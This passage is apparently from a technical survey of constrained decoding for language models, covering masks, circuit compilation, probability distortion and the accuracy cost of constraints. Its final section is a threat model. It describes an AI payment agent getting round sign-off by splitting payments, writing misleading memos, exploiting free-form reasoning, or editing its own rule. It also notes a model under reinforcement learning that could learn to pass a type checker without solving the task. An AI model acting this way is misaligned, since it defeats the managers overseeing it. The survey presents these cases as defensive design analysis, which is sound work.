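These results don't apply to large language models, so Ctrl-G relies on a simpler model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token continuations, and there is no known shortcut for summing a large model's probabilities over all the valid ones.

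Masks avoid counting, but a complicated grammar can still make them slow. Sullivan and Koller's *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reduced the delay by up to 75 times by compressing the set of tokens that an engine has to search, which left an overhead of about 1.2–2 times on the hardest grammars. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the correct mask depends only on which texts the grammar permits, so developers can also rewrite a grammar for speed without changing what it enforces.

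Under a token limit, a partial text must be completable within the remaining tokens, so the decoder in *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the distance to a complete text and uses it to rule out tokens that lead too far away.

### Rules about what a program means

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that completability is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether a partial program can be completed into one that obeys the rule. This holds even when a computer can decide whether any finished program obeys it. A partial program can have infinitely many continuations, and testing them one at a time never proves that they all fail. A length limit makes the number of continuations finite. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Ctrl-G, point out that a finite automaton can then represent any rule, but the automaton may be far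 too large to build.

ChopChop analyses all the completions of a partial program together. In one example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and has written "1+2" so far. ChopChop blocks "+", because that would make 2 one of the numbers. It allows another "2", because the model could go on to write "1+221". To work this out, ChopChop represents the infinite set of possible sums as a finite structure that refers to itself. One function removes sums that contain even numbers, another removes sums with odd totals, and ChopChop checks whether any sums are left.

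Developers write these functions for each rule, and the functions for difficult rules may only be approximate. If they remove too much, ChopChop blocks valid programs, as Mündler and colleagues' type checker sometimes does. If they remove too little, the model may reach a point where it can no longer produce a valid program. It still can't finish an invalid one if the decoder checks the whole program before allowing the end marker.

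### Why compilation can blow up

A partly filled-in propositional formula is completable if some values for the remaining fields make it true. Knowledge compilation can't make this easy to check for every rule. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong, no compiled form can both represent every formula compactly and answer completability questions quickly. More preparation time wouldn't help, because the obstacle is the size of the compiled form.

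A decision diagram can also be large simply because its questions are in a bad sequence. Suppose that each of 20 yes/no fields on an order must match the corresponding field in the company's records. If each order field is followed immediately by its counterpart, the diagram needs three questions per pair, or 60 in total. If all 20 order fields come first, the diagram needs a separate branch for each of the 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, because each set matches a different record, and the total rises to more than three million questions.

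For some functions, no variable order keeps the diagram small. *Upper and lower bounds on the OBDD-width of a special integer multiplication* (Qin, 2026) reviews results on diagrams that compute the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers. In 1991 Bryant proved that every order requires at least 2^(n/8) nodes, and in 2005 Woelfel raised this lower bound to 2^(n/2)/61, which is about 70 million nodes for two 64-bit numbers and 3 × 10¹⁷ for two 128-bit numbers.

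Ordinary software can check almost instantly that an invoice's total equals quantity times price, but this rule is a poor candidate for a decision diagram. The company would do better to let the model fill in the quantity and price and have its own software calculate the total.

*Treewidth* helps designers predict whether a rule will compile to a manageable size. They write the rule as a list of conditions, draw a dot for each field, and connect two dots if their fields appear in the same condition. Treewidth measures how far this drawing is from a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, a k-by-k grid has k, and a drawing connecting every pair of n fields has n − 1. The payment rule has the conditions "not A, or S" and "not N, or S". Its drawing is a tree with S in the middle, and it stays a tree if the company adds more warning signs that require sign-off.

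*On OBDDs for CNFs of bounded treewidth* (2013) compares the sizes of two kinds of diagram for rules with n fields and treewidth k. Ignoring constant factors, the size is at most 2ᵏn for a sentential decision diagram (SDD) and at most nᵏ for an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD). Some rules need an OBDD of size at least n^(k/4). With 1,000 fields and a treewidth of 10, the upper bound is about a million for an SDD and 10³⁰ for an OBDD. At a treewidth of 40, even the SDD bound is about 10¹⁵.

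Exponential growth with treewidth is sometimes unavoidable. *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation (Extended Version)* (2017) proves this for circuits that follow a vtree, when the rule has short conditions without negation and no field appears in many of them. Other rules have high treewidth but still compile to a small diagram. A rule that exactly one of 100 fields must be "yes" connects every field to every other, so its treewidth is 99. An ordered diagram needs only 199 questions for it, because at each field it only has to track whether an earlier one was "yes".

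### Choosing a circuit form

Darwiche and Marquis recommend that designers list the questions an application must answer, then choose the most compact form that answers them all quickly. The table starts with the most compact form. Each form also answers the questions listed above it.

| Form | Restriction it adds | Questions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| DNNF | The inputs of an AND gate share no fields | Completability; listing the valid outputs |
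| d-DNNF | The inputs of an OR gate never overlap | Counting |
| Free binary decision diagram | Every choice is a yes/no question about one field, asked at most once on a path | None known |
| Ordered binary decision diagram | Questions come in the same order on every path | Whether two rules permit the same outputs |
| Ordered diagrams that all share one order | Every rule uses that order | Whether one rule implies another |
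| Full list of valid outputs | No parts are shared | None of these |

Under standard assumptions, each form makes some rules much larger than the form above it does. Sentential decision diagrams, which the original map doesn't include, are a special case of d-DNNF. According to *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026), they allow fast counting, and a fast test of whether one rule implies another if both diagrams use the same vtree.

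A mask needs only a DNNF, but designers may not benefit from this in practice. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that most compilers produce a d-DNNF or something stricter, even when a DNNF would be enough and much smaller. It adds that solving a problem directly can be faster than compiling it first. For designers who do compile, d-DNNF is often the practical choice. In the experiments of *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026), many more problems compiled to d-DNNF than to ordered or sentential diagrams, and in much less time.

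### When two circuits can be multiplied

The semantic probabilistic layer multiplies a model's circuit by a rule's circuit, which is easy if the two share a vtree. If one circuit groups A with N and the other groups N with S, their gates don't match, and multiplying circuits with different structures is #P-hard in general.

*Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an important exception for *contiguous* circuits, in which each gate covers an unbroken stretch of the text. A hidden Markov model has a *linear* structure, which splits off one token at a time. A grammar's circuit needs gates for stretches such as tokens 5 to 12, because a bracketed expression can begin and end anywhere.

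The hidden Markov model and the grammar can still be multiplied, because each stretch of the model's text depends on the rest only through the hidden states at its ends. For each stretch and each pair of end states, the method calculates the probability that the model produces text that fits a given part of the grammar. It then joins neighbouring stretches by summing over the state where they meet.

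The product of the circuit with the linear structure, A, and the other contiguous circuit, B, has size O(|A|²|B|), where |A| and |B| are their numbers of connections. A grammar with m rules becomes a circuit of size O(mn³) for texts of n tokens. The result is the probability of a valid text only if the grammar is unambiguous.

A polynomial-time calculation can still take too many steps to be practical. Ctrl-G's model has 32,768 hidden states. With a grammar of 50 rules and a text of 100 tokens, one step for each combination of a rule, two neighbouring stretches of text and three hidden states comes to about 3 × 10²⁰ steps. By Ctrl-G's formula, a finite automaton with 50 transitions would need about 5 × 10¹² for the same text. Designers who want this kind of look-ahead for nested formats would have to use a much smaller hidden Markov model, or limit the nesting so that an automaton is enough.

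If neither circuit is linear, the bound is O(|A|^(12d)|B|), where d is the depth of A's vtree. For a text of 100 tokens, d is at least 7 and the exponent is at least 84, so the bound is too large to be useful in practice. Van den Broeck lists most other cases as open problems.

### What tractable models can't represent

Hidden Markov models and other probabilistic circuits are called *tractable* because they allow fast *marginalization*, summing over every value of the unspecified fields. In *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that, if #P-hard problems have no fast solution, some functions allow fast marginalization but have no compact circuit of any known kind.

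Their counterexample uses parity rules, each of which requires a group of fields to contain either an odd or an even number of "yes" answers. Error-correcting codes use similar rules. A computer can count the valid outputs with Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations. Each independent rule halves the number of valid outputs, so 100 yes-or-no fields with 10 such rules have 2⁹⁰ valid outputs.

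To show that no compact circuit exists, Broadrick and colleagues used a question that circuits answer easily: how many valid outputs have a given number of "yes" answers? For the payment rule, replace each "yes" input with a variable t and each "no" with 1. The circuit then computes

t(1 + t)(1 + t) + 1 = 1 + t + 2t² + t³.

The coefficients show that one valid order has no "yes", one has a single "yes", two have two and one has three. Counting by number of "yes" answers is #P-hard for the parity rules in the counterexample. A compact circuit would make this count easy, so none exists if the assumption holds. A rule that compiles only to a large circuit may therefore still have a fast algorithm of its own.

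Tractable models also give up expressive power. A computer can quickly check whether an output satisfies a complicated formula, but a compact tractable model of that check would make it easy to count the formula's solutions, which is believed to be hard in general. Language models don't have this restriction, which is one reason a hidden Markov model can only approximate them.

Allowing negative weights recovers some of this power. Ordinary probabilistic circuits can't subtract, which some useful models require. One example is the *determinantal point process*, which favours varied selections. If it selects each of two documents with probability 0.5, it selects both with probability 0.5 × 0.5 − s², where s measures their similarity. For identical documents s is 0.5, so it never selects both. Broadrick and colleagues place these models in a wider class of circuits that relaxes decomposability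 but still allows fast sums. Nobody knows whether decomposable circuits can represent determinantal point processes compactly.

With negative weights, designers have to make sure that no output gets a negative probability. One way is to square the circuit's value, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention as a use of circuit multiplication. Squaring is an easy case of multiplication because a circuit always has the same structure as itself. However, the parity counterexample also applies to circuits with negative weights, so subtraction doesn't remove the basic limit.

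### Exact validity with approximate probabilities

A mask guarantees valid text without any counting, but it distorts the probabilities. Ctrl-G estimates the probability that the language model would go on to produce a valid text after a given token, which Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) call *future validity* in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. An ordinary mask ignores future validity, so its probabilities are right only when all the tokens it allows have the same future validity.

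They measured the resulting error as the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the masked and conditioned payment orders, it is about 0.12. With the language model Qwen3-8B, it was 0.17–0.68 for small sets of JSON texts and 0.996 for short strings of balanced brackets. The unrestricted model would have produced a balanced string only about once in ten million attempts. The masked model always produced valid strings, but their frequencies were far from correct.

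Nie and colleagues prove that calculating future validity exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, even if the model chooses each token independently. They also bound the error from using estimates. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, and the average future validity under the mask is Φ, the distance at that step is at most δ / (Φ − δ). When δ is 0.01, the bound is about 0.02 if Φ is 0.5, but there is no useful bound if Φ is 0.01. Estimates therefore need to be most accurate when valid completions are rare.

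In one test on brackets, looking one token ahead reduced the distance by 14% and slowed generation by less than 1%, but the same method made some JSON results worse. Exact calculation, which is feasible for the short bracket strings, reduced the distance by 97%. As with Ctrl-G, poor estimates don't affect validity, so designers can keep the mask exact and use any spare computing time to improve the probabilities.

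## What restriction costs in accuracy and reasoning

A restriction that a computer can enforce exactly and quickly may still make a model's answers worse. A mask can distort the probabilities of valid outputs, or keep the model from reasoning before it answers. An incomplete restriction can also block correct outputs. These losses have different causes, so fixing one may not fix another.

### Distorted probabilities

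Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate distortion with five-digit binary strings. Their grammar, 00000 | 1(0|1)⁴, permits 00000 and every string that starts with 1, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. If the model generates each digit as 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, all 32 strings are equally likely, so 00000 should make up 1 in 17 valid outputs.

With a mask, the all-zeros string makes up half of the outputs. Both digits are valid at the first step, so the mask changes nothing there and the model picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask allows only more zeros. The other 16 strings share the remaining half, so each has a probability of 1/32.

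The mask gives the wrong probabilities at the first step because it ignores future validity, the chance that the unrestricted model would go on to produce a valid text. That chance is 100% if the first digit is 1 and 1/16 if it is 0. Multiplying each digit's probability by its future validity and renormalizing gives the correct probabilities, 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1.

Reddy and colleagues show how the cost of masking accumulates over a text. A mask turns the original probability p(z) of a valid text z with T tokens into q(z) = p(z) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T), where αₜ is the valid mass at step t. Taking logarithms gives

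log(q(z) / p(z)) = log(1/α₁) + log(1/α₂) + … + log(1/α_T).

The left side, averaged over texts the masked model generates, is the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the original. This divergence measures the cumulative effect of masking, and it equals the expected sum of log(1/αₜ) over those texts.

In the example, masking doesn't change the probability of a string that starts with 1, because the valid mass is 1 at every step. For the string 00000, the valid mass is ½ at four steps, so masking doubles the string's probability four times, which raises its base-2 log probability by 4 bits. The masked model generates 00000 half the time, so the average increase across its outputs is 2 bits.

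Some of this loss is unavoidable. Any method that returns only valid outputs loses at least log(1/Z), where Z is the total probability of valid outputs. Here that minimum is log₂(32/17), or about 0.91 bits, so distortion accounts for the other 1.09 bits. For the payment order with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, masking loses 0.32 bits, of which 0.28 are unavoidable, so the mask distorts very little.

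Forcing a model to produce an unlikely token doesn't always distort its choice among valid outputs. Suppose every valid output starts with a curly bracket, but the model is much more likely to start with "The answer is". The bracket's surprisal may be many bits, but forcing it multiplies the probability of every valid output by the same factor, so their relative frequencies don't change.

### Correcting the distortion

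*Grammar-aligned decoding* means sampling valid texts in the proportions that the unrestricted model gives them. ASAp, a 2024 method for this, starts by setting each allowed token's estimated chance of leading to valid text at 1, and lowers these estimates as it samples and finds dead ends. In the binary example, generating 00000 once reveals every dead end after an initial 0, which corrects the estimate for that 0 to 1/16.

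Real grammars have far more dead ends. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. In their experiment with SQLite test files, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the right distribution than ordinary masked samples.

Their own method, described earlier, repeatedly rewrites part of a text under the mask and then chooses between the old and new versions. This is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo* sampling. The program replaces the current text x with a new version y with probability

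min(1, [P(y) × m(x | y)] / [P(x) × m(y | x)]).

Here P is the model's original probability and m(y | x) is the chance of proposing y when the current text is x. Conditioning on validity would divide both P(y) and P(x) by Z, so Z cancels and the program never has to compute it.

The simplest version rewrites the whole text each time. In the binary example, P is the same for every string, so all that matters is how often the mask proposes each one. It proposes 00000 half the time and each other valid string one time in 32. The program therefore always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to it only one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one round and to 7% after five, close to the correct 5.9%. This requires generating up to five extra texts for each one returned.

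Özgü and colleagues instead do most of the computation before generation. For each grammar, the language model writes 1,000 texts without a mask. A small predictor, trained on these texts, estimates how likely a text is to end up valid, given three things a constraint engine already has: its place in the grammar, the word it is partway through and the candidate next token. During generation, the engine multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this estimate. As with Ctrl-G, a poor estimate can't lead to an invalid text.

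They tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The table gives averages over these grammars, with distortion measured as KL divergence from the correct distribution.

| Method | Divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Mask alone | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples per grammar | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| Mask with a simple predictor (logistic regression) | 0.038 | 2.52 |
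| The same, but using only the next token | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The corrected mask was faster than the plain one, probably because it avoided choices that force the model to write long endings. It was less accurate than the plain mask on two of the 14 grammars and on one of four database queries. With a full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample.

Training the predictor takes up to five minutes and has to be repeated for each new grammar or language model. That is a minor delay for a payment schema that stays in use all year, but a long one for an agent whose schemas change between requests.

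Correcting distortion matters most when people need a varied, representative set of outputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated their SQLite files to search for bugs, and report that files from their sampler made the program run more of its code than files from a plain mask did. When people want one right answer, the correction helps only if the unrestricted model already gives that answer a high probability relative to the other valid outputs.

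### No room to reason

A schema can make the right answer harder to find even when the mask has almost no choices to distort. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return a JSON object with a single answer field. The masked model returns 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14. The schema fixed every token before the answer, so the mask had no choices there to distort, but the model also had nowhere to write down its working.

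Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that restricting a model's output can limit what the model can compute. Their example is *graph reachability*, the question of whether a directed graph has a path from one point to another. For instance, an investigator might ask whether money could have moved from one account to another through any chain of recorded transfers. The answer is yes or no, but finding it may require following many transfers.

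Their Proposition 3.1 applies when the set of permitted answers is finite. The proof has four steps:

1. A language model with a fixed number of layers computes one token at a time. By an earlier theorem, a circuit of constant depth can do the same computation for one token, using *threshold gates*, which test whether the number of inputs equal to 1 is above or below some limit.
2. A finite set of answers has a longest member, so the model never writes more than some fixed number of tokens, N.
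3. The mask adds only a multiplication of fixed size at each token.
4. If each token takes a circuit of depth C, then N of them stacked together have a depth of about N × C. This is still a constant, however long the input is.

The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input. Reachability is among the hardest problems in *NL*, the class of problems that a computer able to guess can solve with very little memory. If reachability were in TC⁰, the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are not equal, a model of this kind that may write only the answer will get some reachability questions wrong.

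Letting the model reason freely before it answers removes this limit. For example, the model could list the accounts that the money can reach in one transfer, then in two, and so on. A suitable model that writes t intermediate tokens can simulate t steps of any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the grammar to "reasoning, then answer", where only the answer has to follow the original rules.

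The proposition assumes a fixed number of layers, deterministic token choice, and internal numbers whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Banerjee and colleagues don't determine what happens when the set of answers is infinite, as with a schema that has a text field of unlimited length. The repair shows that a suitable model exists, but not that any trained model will reason well. The limit is on handling inputs of every size, so it doesn't predict a mistake on a network of 20 accounts.

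The argument depends on how much the model writes before its answer ends, so an unmasked model that gives a one-word answer has the same limitation. Experiments with CRANE, a decoding method based on this analysis, are consistent with this argument. CRANE lets the model write freely until it produces the marker `<<`, enforces the grammar until `>>`, then lets it write freely again. The table gives averages for nine models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems with variables in place of numbers.

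| Method | Correct | Valid syntax |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, immediate answer | 27% | 86% |
| Mask, immediate answer | 28% | 96% |
| No mask, reasoning first | 32% | 89% |
| CRANE | 37% | 94% |

When the models answered immediately, the mask made almost no difference to accuracy. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by about 5 points, and enforcing the grammar on the final expression, as CRANE does, added about 5 more. CRANE's outputs averaged nearly 200 tokens, compared with fewer than 30 for the ordinary mask. CRANE's guarantee covers only text between completed markers, and about 6% of its answers were still invalid.

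Masking did better on another task, translating statements into formal logic, where the grammar already allowed reasoning in comments. All three models tested scored at least as well with masking as with free reasoning, and CRANE raised their scores further, to between 31% and 46%. A developer can also allow reasoning in JSON by putting a text field for it before the answer, although the rule doesn't control what the model writes in that field.

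### Drafting before formatting

CRANE doesn't help when the output has to follow a format from its first token, as a call to an outside tool usually does. Reddy and colleagues therefore have the model write an unconstrained draft first, then write the structured output under a mask, with the draft added to its prompt. Only the structured output leaves the system. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

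They also measured how much the mask reduced accuracy on harder problems from the MATH500 benchmark. The column without a mask gives accuracy with a plain prompt that doesn't mention the format.

| Model size (parameters) | No mask | Mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
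| 8 billion | 39.2% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Describing the JSON format in the prompt, without a mask, lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points. Adding the mask lowered it by another 9 to 28 points. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to low valid mass, because forced tokens such as brackets and field names lead the model into text it would rarely write. A draft makes those tokens more likely. But a schema with only an answer field also stops the model from reasoning, which could explain much of the loss. A draft fixes that too, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

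Drafting recovered between a third and three quarters of the loss on MATH500. The partial recovery is odd, since in the masked step the model mostly has to copy an answer from its draft. Part of the remaining gap may come from scoring. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Isn't Usable* that one model sometimes doubled the backslashes in its formulas when writing JSON. Their scoring program then couldn't read answers that were mathematically correct.

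Drafting requires more generation, but a smaller model can do the formatting. With a 7-billion-parameter model drafting and a 1.5-billion-parameter model formatting, accuracy on GSM8K was about 91%, against 86% for a single 14-billion-parameter model under a mask. Drafting also worked better than using the extra computation to generate more masked answers. Averaged over several models, a single drafted answer was right 78% of the time on GSM8K, against 73% for a majority vote among 13 masked answers.

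### Measuring the constraint tax

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) measured these losses on models with up to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The *constraint tax* is the accuracy a model loses on the same problems when a schema replaces a less strict request for the output. In the main experiment, three models answered simple questions on subjects such as arithmetic and logic, with either a prompt that asked for JSON or a mask that enforced it.

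| Measure | Prompt only | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Output matches the schema | 61.5% | 100% |
| Answer is correct | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is correct and usable by software | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output matches the schema but is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The mask nearly halved the number of correct answers, but the number of usable correct answers barely changed, because many of the lost ones had been in outputs that software couldn't use. Its bigger practical effect was to turn malformed outputs, which software rejects automatically, into well-formed wrong ones that software accepts.

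In a more realistic task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned meeting requests into calendar entries. Its output matched the schema every time, with or without the mask, but the mask lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 incorrect entries produced with the mask, 102 had only the meeting length wrong, such as 180 minutes instead of the requested 30.

The model wrote the entry immediately in both cases, so lost reasoning can't explain this drop. The errors were concentrated in one field, which suggests a problem with how that schema and model interact rather than a general loss of ability. In a payment system, the equivalent error would be a correctly formatted order for the wrong amount.

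One remedy in this case is to let the model write the entry without a mask, check it, and then have ordinary software convert it to the required form. This kept accuracy at 91.5%, but it works only if the model already writes the right fields reliably.

One model in the main experiment, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the mask because it was so poor at producing JSON without it. Ray's formula counts such a gain as a tax of zero, so the average tax over several models would overstate the net loss.

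### Correct outputs that the restriction blocks

Biagiola and colleagues measured how an incomplete restriction affects accuracy, using Mündler and colleagues' type checker for TypeScript. With type constraints, 72.3% of Qwen-2.5-32B's programs passed all tests on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, down from 82.3% without them. Across six models, two benchmarks and three levels of sampling randomness, constrained programs did significantly worse in all but two comparisons and significantly better in none.

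Mündler and colleagues reported gains instead, but they applied the constraints only to programs that had already failed to compile. Constraining every program also affects those that would have been correct. Much of the trouble comes from features the checker doesn't support, such as calling a function before defining it. The checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 compiling programs that a small model wrote without constraints.

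In one task, the model has to count the even and odd palindromes up to a number n. Without constraints, it writes a loop that calls `isPalindrome`, a function it defines further down. This is correct TypeScript. With constraints, the model writes `is` and tries to continue with `P`, but the checker blocks this because no function whose name starts with `isP` exists yet.

The model can't take back the `is`, so it completes the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". It later starts to define a helper called `isN`, but the program never calls it. The result compiles, but `isNaN` returns false for every whole number, so the program can't recognize any palindromes. In other runs, the same forced choice sends the model into a loop until it reaches the time or token limit.

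To isolate the effect of an incomplete grammar, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a format for settings files whose syntax is simple enough to enforce completely. They then removed individual features from the grammar. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference answer.

| Restriction | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
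| Complete syntax | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete syntax without comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete syntax without optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Complete syntax without spaces before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

Compared with no restriction, complete rules raised the smallest model's score by 54% and the middle model's by 2.5%, and made no difference to the largest model's. Forbidding comments did no harm, presumably because the models rarely needed them. But forbidding the space before an equals sign cut the largest model's score by 97%, although the space has no meaning in TOML.

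About 97% of that model's attempts hit the time or token limit, mostly the time limit. The engine tries tokens in order of probability until it finds a valid one, so it slows down when the model assigns high probability to text that the grammar forbids. Another engine might reduce the delay, but the model would still be generating text to which it assigns very low probability.

The designer of a payment schema could easily make the same mistake by forbidding all spaces to prevent endless whitespace. Allowing at most one space in each gap would also prevent endless whitespace, and would let the model write JSON the way it usually does.

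### Training a model to fit its restriction

If designers can't make a restriction complete, they can train the model to avoid what the restriction blocks. Biagiola and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for each program the type checker accepted and 0 otherwise. On HumanEval, this raised Qwen-2.5-32B's score under constraints from 72.3% to 77.6%, but the same model scored 82.0% without constraints.

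The gap between Gemma-2-2B's constrained and unconstrained scores also nearly closed, but mostly because its unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. Its constrained score barely changed, from 32.0% to 32.1%. The reward gave no credit for correct behavior, so the model could learn to write programs that pass the checker but fail the task. The researchers also took the training tasks from the benchmarks they used for the final test, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

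GrammarRL, the method of Tuccio and colleagues, takes validity for granted and rewards meaning instead. During training, the model writes only under the mask, so every candidate is valid. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each candidate in two ways. The *direct* score D is the average log-probability per token of the output given the input. The *reverse* score R is the average log-probability per token of the input given the output, which is high when the output preserves information about the input. The reward is

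r = (1 − λ) × D/σ_D + λ × R/σ_R,

where σ_D and σ_R put the two scores on a similar scale and λ is normally ½. Training makes a candidate more likely if its reward is above the average for the other candidates with the same input. It needs no correct answers written by people.

Tuccio and colleagues illustrate the aim with a model that would otherwise write "great" or "huge", but the grammar forbids both. "Real" has a slightly higher probability than the other allowed words, so the model writes "real disaster", even though the intended meaning was closer to "major success". Training raises the probability of starting with "major", so the model avoids "real disaster".

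On three tasks with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, GrammarRL improved the results of masked generation by an average of 9.8 points. The largest gain, 22.8 points, came when the smallest model translated English into written labels for signs in a sign language. The smallest gain, 1 point, came when it classified scientific abstracts.

Both scores are necessary. Training on the direct score alone tends to favour generic outputs, and it lowered the smallest model's result on the abstracts from 38.4 to 28.8. Training on the reverse score alone lowered the largest model's result on finding names in news text from 75.2 to 59.7. With both scores, every combination of model and task improved.

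*Beam search* is an alternative that needs no training. It keeps several partial texts and continues the most probable ones. With all three models, it beat GrammarRL at finding names, but it requires about three times as much generation for every request. GrammarRL requires training in advance, which developers have to repeat when the grammar changes.

Better prompts can also help, and they are much easier to change. Galeone and colleagues tested their company's tool for rewriting prompts automatically. With its prompts, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave correct answers in valid JSON on 84–87% of GSM8K problems, against 15–52% with a mask and no instructions about the format. The comparison is unfair to masks, because a developer who used one would normally also tell the model what format to use. Prompts also don't guarantee valid output.

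### Larger and newer models

These researchers restricted only open models with at most 80 billion parameters. Many date from 2024, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. Banerjee and colleagues mention that commercial models can be hard to test with CRANE because it needs a model's raw token scores, which some models don't expose.

The losses do not necessarily shrink together as models improve. Stronger models make fewer format errors, so a complete grammar has less to fix, as it did on TOML. An incomplete grammar can do more damage to a strong model, because the damage depends on how strongly the model prefers the outputs that the grammar excludes. The reasoning limit applies to any model with a fixed number of layers that has to answer immediately. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, solved 38% of CRANE's mathematics problems under an ordinary mask and 46% with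 CRANE.

A company can run the same requests through its own model with and without the restriction to measure how much the restriction worsens the answers. Ray recommends separately reporting the shares of outputs that are valid, correct, and valid but wrong. A company that tracked only validity would have seen no difference between the two versions of the calendar assistant.

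## What an optimizer can still exploit inside a valid space

The calendar assistant made its valid but wrong entries by accident, whereas an optimizer can find a bad valid output by searching. Suppose the company rewards its payment agent for settling invoices quickly. If a restriction removes the quickest option, the agent will take the quickest one left, which may be nearly as bad.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine, to a new drug that isn't on any list, to paying people to administer heroin, and eventually to advertising it. Each time, the next-best plan differs just enough from the last one to avoid the penalty.

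According to Arbital, this pattern is likely when a search picks options for their effects, the domain has too many similar options to list, and the designers can't define exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet these conditions, because anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square works like the centre. Businesses often do meet them, and when a law bans a profitable practice, they tend to switch to a near copy that is barely legal.

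A commenter replied that the argument applies mainly to AI systems that maximize an explicit goal with a list of exceptions, which sensible developers wouldn't build anyway. Arbital's author suspected that other designs would contain the same kind of search.

Arbital advises giving an AI a list of approved options instead of a list of banned ones. The five valid payment orders are such a list, and the order form is as easy to check as noughts and crosses. The business around the form is harder to check because the agent may also influence how many payments it makes, when it makes them and what it tells the manager.

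### Where freedom remains

A *residual channel* is any freedom to choose among valid outputs that can still cause an unwanted effect. The payment system has at least six such channels.

| Channel | Example | A way to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among valid outputs | Which of the five orders to write | Fill in fields from the company's records |
| Free-text fields | A memo to the manager | Offer a menu of standard memos |
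| Sequences of valid actions | Several small payments instead of a large one | Apply the rule to the whole history |
| Reasoning before the answer | Notes that another agent later reads | Delete the notes once the order is complete |
| The component that interprets the output | Bank software that misreads an amount | Use a format with only one reading |
| Whoever writes the rule | The threshold for a "large" payment | Keep the rule out of the agent's control |

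An optimizer can still choose a valid order that has a false "yes" for sign-off. A memo gives it much more room to mislead. If the agent is rewarded more when managers sign quickly, training will favour memos that get quick signatures, accurate or not. The company is then back to relying on a detector that may miss some misleading memos.

The extended grammar of Banerjee and colleagues leaves reasoning unrestricted by design. This reasoning can't add to the set of permitted answers, but it can help an agent find the permitted answer that best serves a bad aim. The reasoning also becomes an output itself if it goes into the agent's memory or to another program.

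The effect of a valid order depends on the software that receives it. "10.000" means ten in some countries and ten thousand in others, and a program that resends an order after a lost connection may pay twice. A guarantee about the order's text doesn't prevent either mistake.

The rule can also change. For example, if the agent can add names to the list of known recipients, it can pay new recipients without sign-off. Rules supplied by untrusted users can weaken a model's refusals.

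### Splitting a payment

Suppose the company counts payments of $10,000 or more as large. A $45,000 payment to a known supplier then needs sign-off, but five $9,000 payments don't. Each of the five orders correctly has "no" in all three fields and obeys the rule. The company wanted a manager to check before $45,000 left its account, but its rule applies to one order at a time.

The company can prevent this with a rule that checks the payment history and requires sign-off whenever a new payment would bring that month's unapproved payments to the same recipient to $10,000 or more. The first $9,000 payment goes out, but the second needs a signature because the total would be $18,000.

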